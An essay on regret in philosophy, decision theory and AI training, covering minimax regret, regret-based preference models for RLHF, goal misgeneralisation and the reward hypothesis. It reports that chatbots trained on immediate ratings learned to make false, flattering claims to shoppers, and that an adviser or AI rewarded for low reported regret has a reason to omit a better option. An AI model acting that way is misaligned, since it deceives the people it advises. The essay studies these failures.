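### The mother who cannot regret her decision

People also form new attachments over time. In *The View from Here*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace discusses a teenage girl who decides to have a child, although she has good reason to wait. Years later she loves her child and cannot regret the decision. Derek Parfit made the example famous, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

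Wallace is writing about all-in regret, which is regret on balance. As Holroyd explains, Wallace thinks it resembles an intention directed at the past, so nobody can coherently hold both that an event should have happened and that it should not have. He also thinks that someone who affirms a thing unconditionally must affirm whatever was necessary for it to exist. The mother affirms her child, who would not exist if she had waited. So she cannot regret her decision all-in, but she can still judge that it was unjustified.

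Wallace's second principle has odd consequences. It implies that a woman whose parents met because of a war could not regret the war all-in if she unconditionally affirmed her own life. It seems more natural to say that she can be glad she exists without approving of everything that led to it, and the mother might say the same about her child. Holroyd also asks why affirmation should spread to an event's necessary causes when regret apparently does not.

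The example causes trouble for regret scores as long as the mother reasonably doesn't regret her decision, even if she could. Na'aman (2015), in *Loving, Valuing, Regretting, and Being Oneself*, argues that a change in attachments can give someone a reason to affirm an act she had most reason to avoid at the time. If that is right, the mother's lack of regret is a fitting response to her life as it is now. A person's lack of regret, even when entirely rational, therefore does not show that her decision was good.

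In *The Impossibility of Regret*, Blumenthal-Barby applies this to medicine, where researchers often ask patients to rate their regret. A patient may say she has no regrets and still think her decision was wrong.

### Being glad later

The girl might reason that if she has a child now, she will be glad she did, so perhaps she should. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that this does not follow, even if the prediction is true and her gladness will be reasonable. Her gladness will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, but that child does not exist when she is deciding, so she does not yet have that reason. She would presumably be just as glad of a child she had at thirty, so the same reasoning would also support waiting.

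Harman argues against the idea that people should choose what they expect to be glad of. Someone could hold this idea while accepting that the mother's lack of regret does not justify her past decision. In another of Harman's examples, parents are deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some access to sound. They may correctly expect that if they refuse the implant, they will later love the person their child has become and be glad of their choice. Harman thinks this expectation is no reason to refuse.

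Wallace similarly concludes that deaf adults can be glad to be deaf, because their most valued activities depend on it, and still want their children to hear without being inconsistent. Blumenthal-Barby replies that the right decision is less clear for a deaf child than for the teenage girl. That seems correct, but the parents would still need a reason other than their future gladness.

Expecting to be glad is often a good guide in ordinary life. Someone tempted to skip a vaccination may know that she will be glad she got it if there is an outbreak. Her later gladness would depend on her health, which she already cares about. So a patient who asks which treatment she will be glad of should also ask why she will be glad of it. If former patients say that needing help with washing bothered them less than they had feared, that is useful information about something she cares about now.

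### When the choice changes the chooser

In the mother's case, we assumed that the girl had good reason to wait. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices where this is harder to judge. She calls an experience transformative if a person cannot know what it is like until she has had it, and having it changes what she cares about most. Becoming a parent is one of her main examples. Before such a choice, a person does not know how she would feel afterwards, and it is unclear why her present values should decide rather than the ones she would acquire.

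In the earlier weighted sums for the three treatments, A scores $2+8w$ and C scores $9-6w$, where $w$ is the weight on years. Suppose the patient's weight is now 0.3. Then C scores 7.2 and A scores 4.4, so she would have a regret of 2.8 if she took A. But if she took A, living with her family's help might make her value her time with them more and raise her weight to 0.7. A would then score 7.6 and C 4.8, so she would have no regret about A. If she took C and her weight stayed at 0.3, she would have no regret about that either.

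The change could also go the other way. With A, years of dependence might make her long for independence and keep her weight at 0.3. With C, the shortage of time might raise it to 0.7. Her regret would then be 2.8 whichever she took. In both versions, her later regret score is the same for A and C, so it cannot help her choose between them.

She could use her present weight, which favours C, on the grounds that she is the one choosing. But if she expects her values to change for good reasons, she may not want to decide by her present ones alone. She can use reports from other patients to help predict the change, but not to settle which set of values to use. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like. A patient may well care about this, but she cannot get a regret score from the answer.

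### Learning only one's own outcome

So far we have assumed that the patient knows what the other treatments would have done. In practice, people usually see only the result of what they chose. Bonanno gives the example of an employer who learns how good a new recruit is but never how good the other applicants would have been.

Bonanno extends minimax regret to such cases by assuming that a person can regret an act only if she knows that some other act would have been better, meaning that it does at least as well in every state that fits what she has learned and better in at least one. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the first of three acts pays $10, $10 and $2 in the three states, the second pays $1, $30 and $1, and the third pays $4, $18 and $7.

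| Act | What her payoff tells her | Worst regret if she learns the state | Worst regret if she learns only her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 means state 1 or 2; 2 means state 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Second | 1 means state 1 or 3; 30 means state 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third | Each payoff identifies the state | 12 | 12 |

If she takes the first act and gets 10 dollars, the state may be 1, where the first act is best, or 2, where the second act would have paid 30. No other act is at least as good in both states, so by Bonanno's rule she has no regret. She can regret the first act only in state 3, where she falls short by 5.

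If she takes the second act and gets 1 dollar, she knows that the state is 1 or 3 and that either of the other acts would have paid more. She could have missed up to 9 dollars. So minimax regret now recommends the first act instead of the second, although the first had the largest possible regret when she could learn the state. In state 2 she still gets 20 dollars less than she could have, but this no longer counts.

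Bonanno also lets the chooser be less pessimistic by giving some weight to the smallest possible regret as well as the largest. If the largest gets less than half the weight, she goes back to choosing the second act. When she always learns the state, the weights make no difference in this example.

### Hiding the alternatives

People seem to avoid finding out what they missed. Bonanno describes an experiment by Richard Larrick and Terry Boles in which job recruits negotiated a signing bonus while holding an alternative offer of uncertain value. Some would learn that value only if the negotiation failed, while others would learn it either way. The first group was more willing to accept a low bonus, since an agreement meant they would never find out whether the alternative was better.

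In experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, and always learned the result of the one they chose. If they were going to learn the result of one of the gambles whatever they chose, they tended to choose that gamble, whether it was the safe one or the risky one. This let them avoid learning the result of the other. Trying to avoid regret can therefore make people either more or less cautious, depending on what they expect to learn.

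Ignorance does not always spare people regret, though. *The One That Got Away* (Feiler and Müller-Trede, 2022) reports four studies, the first with 800 people and, according to *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* (Sanchez, 2022), a mock dating app. People were more likely to feel regret when they did not see how the alternative would have turned out. When someone chooses among many uncertain options, the runner-up has often come close because she overrated it. She discovers the faults of the option she chose but not those of the runner-up, so she keeps overrating it. This counts against Bonanno's assumption as a description of felt regret, since these people did not know that they had missed something better.

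Regret also depends on which alternatives people notice. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues had people look for emeralds in a computer game by choosing one of 36 blocks. On some rounds, players first had to pick out a few blocks to consider, which did not affect their chances. They reported about 7 points more regret, on a scale from 0 to 100, after losing those rounds. But the more blocks they had to consider, the less regret they reported.

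An adviser can therefore lower a regret score without improving anyone's outcome, by leaving out an option. Suppose a doctor tells the patient about treatments A and B but not C. With a weight of 0.3 on years, B scores 5.3 and A scores 4.4, so she takes B and believes she has missed nothing. C would have scored 7.2, so her regret score is 1.9 when measured against all three treatments. Rewarding an adviser, whether a doctor or an AI system, for low reported regret gives the adviser a reason not to mention C.

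Savage's definition avoids this problem because it compares the patient's outcome with the best she could have had, whether or not she finds out about it. But someone has to estimate that best outcome. If she takes B, nobody will see how long she would have lived with A, so the accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

### What an expression of regret reveals

The doctor could try to learn the patient's values from what she says about her choice. Stuart Armstrong, in *Normative assumptions*, argues that this works only if we assume something about how her words relate to her values. Any behaviour, including speech, that fits a person who wants something and pursues it perfectly also fits a person who wants the opposite and always does the worst thing for getting it. More observations won't separate the two explanations, because both predict the same behaviour. Armstrong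 calls an assumption that separates them a normative assumption, and one candidate is that people's expressions of regret reveal what they really value.

In his example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. It seems obvious that she prefers the sword, but she may have reasons for saying these things that have nothing to do with which gift she wants. Let $\alpha$ be how much more she values getting the sword than getting the phone. Let $\beta$ be the value to her of saying that she is happy instead of unhappy, whichever gift she gets. Let $\gamma$ be any extra value of saying so after getting the sword, and $\delta$ any extra value of saying so after getting the phone. If she is rational, her words tell us only that

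$$\beta+\gamma\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta+\delta\le 0.$$

The value of the sword, $\alpha$, does not appear in either condition, because she chose what to say but not which gift to receive. If we assume that her expressions of regret are accurate, we can add that $\alpha$ is not negative. Even then, we can't be sure that she is rational, because she might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be very bad at lying. It would help to see whether she tries to get the sword when she has the chance, provided we also prefer simpler explanations of her behaviour.

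Armstrong thinks the assumption is only partly right, because people's sincerity depends on the situation. A patient may tell her surgeon she has no regrets and tell a friend she has many. We could ask people when such statements are likely to be sincere, but then we have to assume those answers are accurate. One commenter on Armstrong's essay imagines a person who regrets every choice, so we could not infer from her regret which options she preferred.

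Armstrong goes further and treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of a person's values, because no observation could establish those assumptions. Another commenter objects that this seems to presuppose that no moral facts exist independently of us. But someone who thinks the patient's values are facts to be discovered still needs an assumption about how her words relate to those values.

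### Adding two people's regrets

Suppose a hospital can afford only one of the three treatments and has two patients. The first is the patient who ranked C first and A last, and whose answers placed B's utility seven tenths of the way from A's to C's. The second ranks A first and C last, and is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives him A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise. If each patient's best treatment has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, their regrets are as follows.

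| Treatment | First patient | Second patient | Total | Total if the first counts double | Total if the second counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

B has the lowest total if the patients count equally, C if the first counts double, and A if the second counts double. We can't tell from the patients' answers about gambles which column to use, because the unit of each patient's scale is arbitrary. To add their regrets, we have to assume how large a unit on one patient's scale is compared with a unit on the other's.

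By running both scales from 0 to 1, we assumed that the difference between the best and worst treatment matters equally to both patients. But one patient might care far more than the other about which treatment they get. The assumption also makes the total depend on which treatments are available, just as rescaling years and independence did.

Asking people to rate their regret does not solve the problem of comparing it between people. Petrova and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, partly because people use scales differently. This worked for their purpose of comparing the same person's rounds, but it removes any information about whether one person feels more regret than another. For example, one person's ratings of 80 and 90 and another's ratings of 10 and 20 would both become −5 and 5.

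Adding people's regrets requires the same comparison of their units as adding their utilities, even though a regret of zero has a fixed meaning. The utilities of each person's best option add the same amount to every option's total regret, as they did when we averaged regret over weights, so the option with the least total regret is always the one with the greatest total utility. We also have to assume that each person's preferences are complete enough to give a score, and that smaller losses to others can outweigh a large loss to one person. Someone who rejects the last assumption might minimise the largest regret that anyone has, but that also requires a common unit.

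The same difficulty arises within one life if a treatment changes the patient's values. Her regret for choosing A was 2.8 with a weight of 0.3, and her regret for choosing C was also 2.8 with a weight of 0.7. The two are equal only because we made her weights add up to 1 both before and after the change, which her preferences did not require.

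## What a machine trained to minimise regret takes over from its score

Engineers who build a machine to make decisions have to settle weights and units in advance, because the machine needs a number for every option it compares. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the usual design for self-driving cars. At each step, the planning software considers several possible paths and takes the one with the lowest penalty, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, keeping to the centre of the lane and energy use. Engineers choose the weights by running test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody presents these weights as a defensible ethical judgement, although they help determine how the car spreads risk among road users in ordinary traffic.

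If the engineers trained the car to minimise its expected regret instead of its expected cost, it would drive exactly as before.

### Why the choice stays the same

Let $p_s$ be the probability of state $s$. Averaging the regret score of an act $a$ over the states gives

$$\sum_s p_s R(a,s)=\sum_s p_s\max_{b\in M}U(b,s)-\sum_s p_s\,U(a,s).$$

The first term on the right is the expected best score, which is the same for every act as long as the act changes neither the probabilities nor the menu. The act with the least expected regret is then the act with the highest expected score. Anderson and Zachary state the same equivalence for costs.

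We can check this with Bonanno's three acts. If the three states are equally likely, the acts pay $7.33, $10.67 and $9.67 on average, and their average regrets are $8.33, $5 and $6. For each act, the two figures add up to $15.67, which is the average of the best payoffs in each state. The second act has both the highest average payoff and the lowest average regret.

The weights determine the car's values, whatever the engineers call the target. The next table uses invented numbers for three ways of dealing with a cyclist ahead. Each option's penalty is the sum of its discomfort, its delay, and its risk times a weight. The last three columns show the regret under different weights on risk.

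| Path | Risk | Discomfort | Delay | Regret, weight 1 | Regret, weight 3 | Regret, weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Pass widely | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait behind | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The car passes the cyclist closely, passes widely or waits, depending on the weight, and its regret is zero every time. A perfect record would show that the software had followed its weights, but not whether the weights were right.

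### When regret does make a difference

The expected best score does not affect which choice minimises regret, because we averaged over the states and the machine could not change the benchmark. If either condition fails, minimising regret can lead to a different choice than maximising the score.

The benchmark can affect the choice when a designer compares acts by their worst case instead of their average. Among Bonanno's acts, the second was best under minimax regret, while the third was best under the rule based on the worst payoff. If we measure each act's shortfall from the median payoff in each state instead of the best one, the largest shortfalls are 8, 3 and 0, so the third act is best. Under averaging, the best payoff and the median payoff would lead to the same choice, since both drop out of the comparison.

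The benchmark can also matter on average if the machine can influence it, as the doctor did by leaving out treatment C. An engineer who wants to use regret as a target needs a benchmark that the machine cannot influence.

Finally, a designer could give large regrets more than proportional weight. The same weighting led the regret-averse patient to choose surgery over tablets. This is a real change in values, but it comes from the designer's choice of weights.

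### What a regret bound promises

Computer scientists also use regret to judge programs that learn by repeated choice. Suppose a program chooses among $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds, and after each round it learns every option's score, from 0 to 1. Its regret is the total score of the best single option over all the rounds minus its own total.

A standard algorithm called Hedge gives each option a weight of 1 at the start. After each round, it multiplies the weight of each option by $e^{\eta g}$, where $g$ is the option's score in that round and $\eta$ is a learning rate. It then picks an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so options that have scored well become more likely to be picked.

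The bound on its regret takes only a few steps. Let $G^*$ be the total score of the best option and $G$ the program's expected total. At the end, the sum of the weights is at least $e^{\eta G^*}$, because it includes the weight of the best option. The sum starts at $K$, and a standard inequality shows that it can grow to at most $Ke^{\eta G+\eta^2T/8}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

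$$G^*-G\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best learning rate is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, which makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$. With three options and 10,000 rounds, the program's expected regret is at most about 74, or less than 0.01 per round. Regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an opponent sets the scores to make learning hard.

This guarantee is impressive, but it compares the program only with using a single option in every round. Suppose a car can brake or continue, and each is right half the time. An attentive driver would be right every time, but a program that was right only half the time would still have no regret, because always braking or always continuing would do no better.

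The guarantee also covers only the score that the program receives. Suppose the engineers left out how much a close pass frightens cyclists, which would be worth 0.2 per pass if they had included it. The program might learn that passing closely scores best and do so 10,000 times. Its expected regret would still be at most 74, but it would have caused 2,000 units of fright. With more training, the scored regret per pass would shrink further, while the fright per pass would stay the same. (Pareto regret has a similar gap, because a program can keep it low by learning from one dimension.)

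### Preferences based on regret

Engineers can rarely write down a score for everything that matters, so they often derive one from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer. A program fits a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour, to their answers. It then trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible.

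The reward function it finds depends on how it assumes people choose. Most researchers assume that a person is more likely to prefer the piece with the higher total reward. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are two short clips, the assumption is

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\sigma_1)-r(\sigma_2))}},$$

where $r(\sigma)$ is the sum of the rewards in a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regrets instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the reward that the best policy would expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the machine first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The regret of a clip is

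$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr],$$

and the probability of preferring $\sigma_1$ becomes

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Suppose a van loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps in the opposite direction. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random. But the first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4, because the van now needs seven more steps instead of three. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

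This kind of regret compares each action with the best one available from the van's position at that step. When each action has only one possible result, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the regret of a clip is the value of its first state minus the sum of its rewards and the value of its last state. The regret model therefore takes account of where a clip ends up, which the total reward leaves out.

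To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues hired people online and taught them to play a delivery game on a grid. Players gained 50 dollars for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a dollar or two. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Prediction error on a standard measure was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typically giving a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, to the answer a person gave.

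This improvement is modest, but it helped the program learn. When the program had few answers to learn from, it found a nearly optimal policy more often with the regret model. With many answers, it found one with either model, though the regret model usually still did slightly better.

The experiment does not show that people have a common scale for unlike outcomes, because the researchers supplied one, in dollars, before asking anyone for a preference. They also dropped every "can't tell" answer, though those answers might have revealed the lack of a common scale.

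### Good decisions with bad results

Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data from people who follow the regret model, a program can always find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The total-reward model has no such guarantee. If we add two points to every step of the van's journey, each step earns a point instead of losing one. Two clips of the same length still differ in total reward by the same amount, so the total-reward model predicts the same preferences. But the best policy is now to drive around forever.

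Adding a constant to a utility function was harmless in the first section because the constant applied once to each outcome. Here it applies once to each step, so longer journeys gain more from it. This changes regret, which depends on which action is best.

The regret model makes strong assumptions. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, so it has no regret even when it loses. The model therefore predicts that people will tend to prefer a clip of the risky action losing to a clip of the safe action. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on how researchers train and question them.

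### Learning without a reward function

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used the regret model to skip the reward function altogether. They assume that the best policy keeps some randomness, with a constant $\alpha$ setting how much. Under that assumption, the regret of an action is proportional to how unlikely the best policy is to take it:

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)=-\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s),$$

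where $\pi^*(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the best policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program can put this into the formula for preferences and adjust its policy until the preferred clips have less regret than the others.

The method was tested on six simulated tasks for a robot arm. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the program received the robot's position directly, the method beat the main alternative on five of the six. When the program received camera images instead, with equally sparse comparisons, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks, but the new one ran 1.6 times faster and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

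The preferences in these tests came from another program, which the researchers had trained until it succeeded every time. Those preferences followed the regret model by design, so they couldn't show that people choose this way. The results were mixed on four sets of real human preferences. The new method scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the main alternative on one set, but 48.3 against 71.6 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the set where it scored lower followed fixed rules instead of judging regret.

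If people do choose by regret, engineers who assume total reward will misread their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case, in which the program learns $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is minus the regret, and treats it as a reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that maximising this quantity still leads to an equivalent best policy. This is because subtracting $V^*(s)$ changes the score of every action in a state by the same amount. The mistake is therefore harmless for the best policy if the program learns the quantity accurately, but engineers who read its values as amounts of reward would misjudge what each step was worth.

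### Later work on the regret model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same delivery game to try to change how people choose, rather than describe it. Some participants saw the total reward of each clip, others saw its regret, and a third group saw neither. People's preferences moved towards whichever number they saw. Teaching people to work out either number had a similar effect within the game. The training in total reward carried over to a second game, about a spaceship, but the training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired people out.

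The way engineers ask for preferences can change the answers even if people's values stay the same. If someone is trying to follow a rule, her answers are better evidence about her values when the program assumes that rule. But this only helps once she has a definite reward in mind to apply the rule to.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people may not know the best policy, and so cannot judge how far a clip falls short of it. They assume instead that people add up the rewards in the clip and estimate how well the policy they are watching would do afterwards. In a race, for instance, a viewer can see that a runner is heading the right way without knowing the fastest route. The objection is reasonable, especially for tasks that people find hard, but the viewer still needs a single score that combines the clip with what is likely to follow.

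Much language model training deals with one response at a time, where the choice between regret and total reward usually makes no difference. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to the separate steps of a response. Its method, RePO, compares the best value attainable at each point with the value of taking the next step and then continuing as the model that wrote the text would. RePO therefore penalises a promising step if that model would probably have gone wrong later.

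They compared RePO with DPO, a common method of training a model directly on preferences, and with KTO, which draws on prospect theory, another account of how people choose under risk. On a chat test that adjusts for response length, the larger of two models won 55.1% of comparisons after training with RePO, 52.3% with KTO and 32.9% with DPO. On another chat test, KTO beat RePO by 63.9% to 60.1%. The larger model also did better with KTO than with the main version of RePO on all five mathematics tests, while the smaller model did better with RePO on four of them.

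These results are good evidence that RePO improves on DPO. KTO does about as well without using regret, though, so they are only weak evidence that regret explains the improvement. In the mathematics training, the preferred response was the one with the correct answer, so RePO's score came from an answer key.

### A mouse that runs to the wrong place

Minimax regret can help a machine learn the goal its designers rewarded. Suppose engineers reward a simulated mouse for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to run to the corner rather than to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere when the engineers deploy the mouse, it will run skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

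*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can leave a machine with the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese worth one point, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every thousand mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 points of the best possible, it may produce this mouse.

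Minimising average regret over the same mazes is equivalent to maximising the average score, so it would not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the mazes, and it tries to find those where the mouse's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese far from the corner, and the mouse then has to learn to find it.

The paper proves that this works if both sides do their jobs well enough. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy has zero regret in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum falls short by at most 0.01 in any maze, and therefore also on average over any mix of mazes.

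An adversary that looked for the lowest score would be less useful. If some mazes had no route to the cheese, the adversary could choose only those, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Those mazes cause no regret because no policy could do better in them. The operator of Britain's electricity system prefers regret to total cost for a similar reason.

The experiments varied the proportion of training mazes in which the cheese was not in the corner. Ordinary training went wrong until this proportion reached about 10%. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at much lower proportions. But when these mazes were rare enough, even regret-based training could fail, because the adversary could not concentrate on mazes it had hardly ever encountered.

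In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the highest score the mouse had achieved so far. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the unusual mazes, so the method underestimated how much better the mouse could have done there. When the researchers supplied the true best score, the method succeeded even with very few unusual mazes.

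The researchers also supplied the reward for the cheese, and they assume it is reliable in the unusual mazes. Under that assumption, the results show that training with minimax regret can make a machine follow its score more faithfully in new situations. If engineers had mistakenly rewarded the corner, the same training would have taught the mouse to find the corner more reliably. The training also cannot add a dimension that the reward leaves out.

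### Asking people after they see the outcome

In other cases, the mistake is in the feedback. People often rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out, so they may reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the customer. Some chatbots learned from ratings the customer gave straight after the conversation, and others from ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer finding out that a new television lacked the promised resolution.

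Chatbots trained on immediate ratings got higher ratings as training went on, but their advice got worse. One told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic.

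The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning how their purchase turned out. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Researchers' utility score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
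| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This large difference is hard to explain except by the quality of the advice. But the researchers decided what counted as good advice. They gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and used a simple formula for utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying twice as much as necessary scores 0.5, so one unsuitable purchase cancels out two such overpriced ones. The formula therefore sets an exchange rate between overpaying and buying the wrong product, even if that rate seems reasonable for televisions.

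Participants also learned little about what they had missed. Buyers found out whether their product met the requirement, but people who bought nothing got no new information. This feedback can expose a false promise, but it may not expose a chatbot that talks someone out of a purchase that would have suited them. Simulating hindsight would be harder still for the patient with three treatments. A simulation could describe three more years of life or four more points of independence, but she would have to decide how to compare them.

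### Whether one reward can express any goal

All these methods assume that a single number at each step can represent what people want. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. In 2021, David Silver, Sutton and colleagues hypothesised that maximising reward is also enough to account for intelligence.

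*Scalar reward is not enough*, a 2021 reply to Silver and colleagues, argues against relying on a single number. It quotes their defence, which is that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as different attitudes to time and risk. They are right, but someone has to supply the weights. The separate terms are also hard to recover once the software has combined them. If a car records only a total penalty of 13, its engineers can't tell whether it passed too closely or waited too long. If it records risk, discomfort and delay separately, they can change the weights and recalculate.

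*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what we mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences and identifies the conditions those preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. These include the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity).

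Adding up rewards over time requires a further condition. If a step earns reward $r$ and the machine multiplies all later rewards by $\gamma$, then putting that step before a future worth $U$ gives a total of $r+\gamma U$. Putting the same step before any two futures must therefore multiply the difference in their worth by $\gamma$. Someone who wants variety breaks this condition, because she may prefer a week in Rome to a week in Paris, but not if she has just spent a week in Rome.

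*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks are impossible to express with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A simple case is a robot that comes to two corners and should turn the same way at both. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first corner, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ the rewards at the second. Both matching pairs have to earn more than both mixed pairs, so

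$$l_1+l_2>l_1+r_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_1+r_2>r_1+l_2.$$

The first condition requires $l_2>r_2$, and the second requires $r_2>l_2$. The engineers can resolve this contradiction by including the robot's first turn in its state. The same solution works for the traveller's wish for variety if the state includes where she has been.

No amount of memory solves the problem of incommensurable options, because they violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can only encode goals that leave no room for incomparable or incommensurable options. An engineer might also want a car never to accept any added risk of a collision for any gain in comfort. Continuity, a separate requirement, forbids this preference. With any finite weight on risk, a large enough gain in comfort would justify some extra risk.

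Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that people with incomplete preferences do not yet have a definite goal. If so, the hypothesis survives, but it no longer covers everything people care about when they choose. A hospital could still write a reward function for the patient who finds B and C incommensurable, but the function would have to rank them or treat them as equal, and neither fits her preferences.

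## Whether a machine can recognise a choice that no score settles

A hospital's software could report that treatments B and C are incommensurable for the patient and leave the choice to her, instead of scoring them. Several philosophers think that a machine built to optimise cannot do this. If they are right, it will make the choice for her without anyone noticing that there was a choice to make, and it will record a regret of zero.

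### The argument from a single number

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that engineers train machine learning systems to do well on an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Like any scoring function, it cannot represent options as on a par. Goodman concludes that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve.

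The main example is fairness in hiring software. An employer may want the software's estimates to be equally well calibrated for men and women, and may also want suitable candidates of both sexes to get the same average score. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that conditions like these generally conflict. Goodman infers that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one. But the proof shows only that the employer can't satisfy every definition at once, not that the definitions are on a par. The patient can't get everything she wants from one treatment either, yet treatment A may still be plainly best for her.

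Goodman also confuses the score a machine gives each option with the number it is trained to minimise. Engineers could collect pairs of treatments that patients had labelled "first better", "second better", "equal" or "hard", and train a system to predict the labels. Its objective function would be a single number, the prediction error, yet the system could answer "hard". So Goodman's argument applies to machines that choose by scoring the options, as a self-driving car does, but not to machine learning in general.

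*The Specification Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. It argues that a utility function for such values must weight them arbitrarily, switch between conflicting rankings or leave some of them out. But engineers could instead keep several utility functions at once.

### Two problems for optimisers

Wang makes the argument more precise by looking at the two usual ways of pursuing several objectives. Combining them in a weighted score assumes completeness. Listing every Pareto-optimal option avoids weights, but the list includes easy choices as well as hard ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal, since only the second includes cake. The list also cannot separate incommensurable options from equally good ones. Someone might be exactly indifferent between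 three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or might find them incommensurable, and both bundles would be on the list either way.

Wang calls this the identification problem. The resolution problem is that a machine could not resolve a hard choice even if it identified one. Wang uses "resolving" to mean forming a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. Sartre's student might do this by deciding what matters most to him. If he tossed a coin instead, he would know where to go but would still have no preference. Wang argues that no current AI can revise its objectives as people do, because even systems that adjust their own rewards follow procedures that people designed for human purposes.

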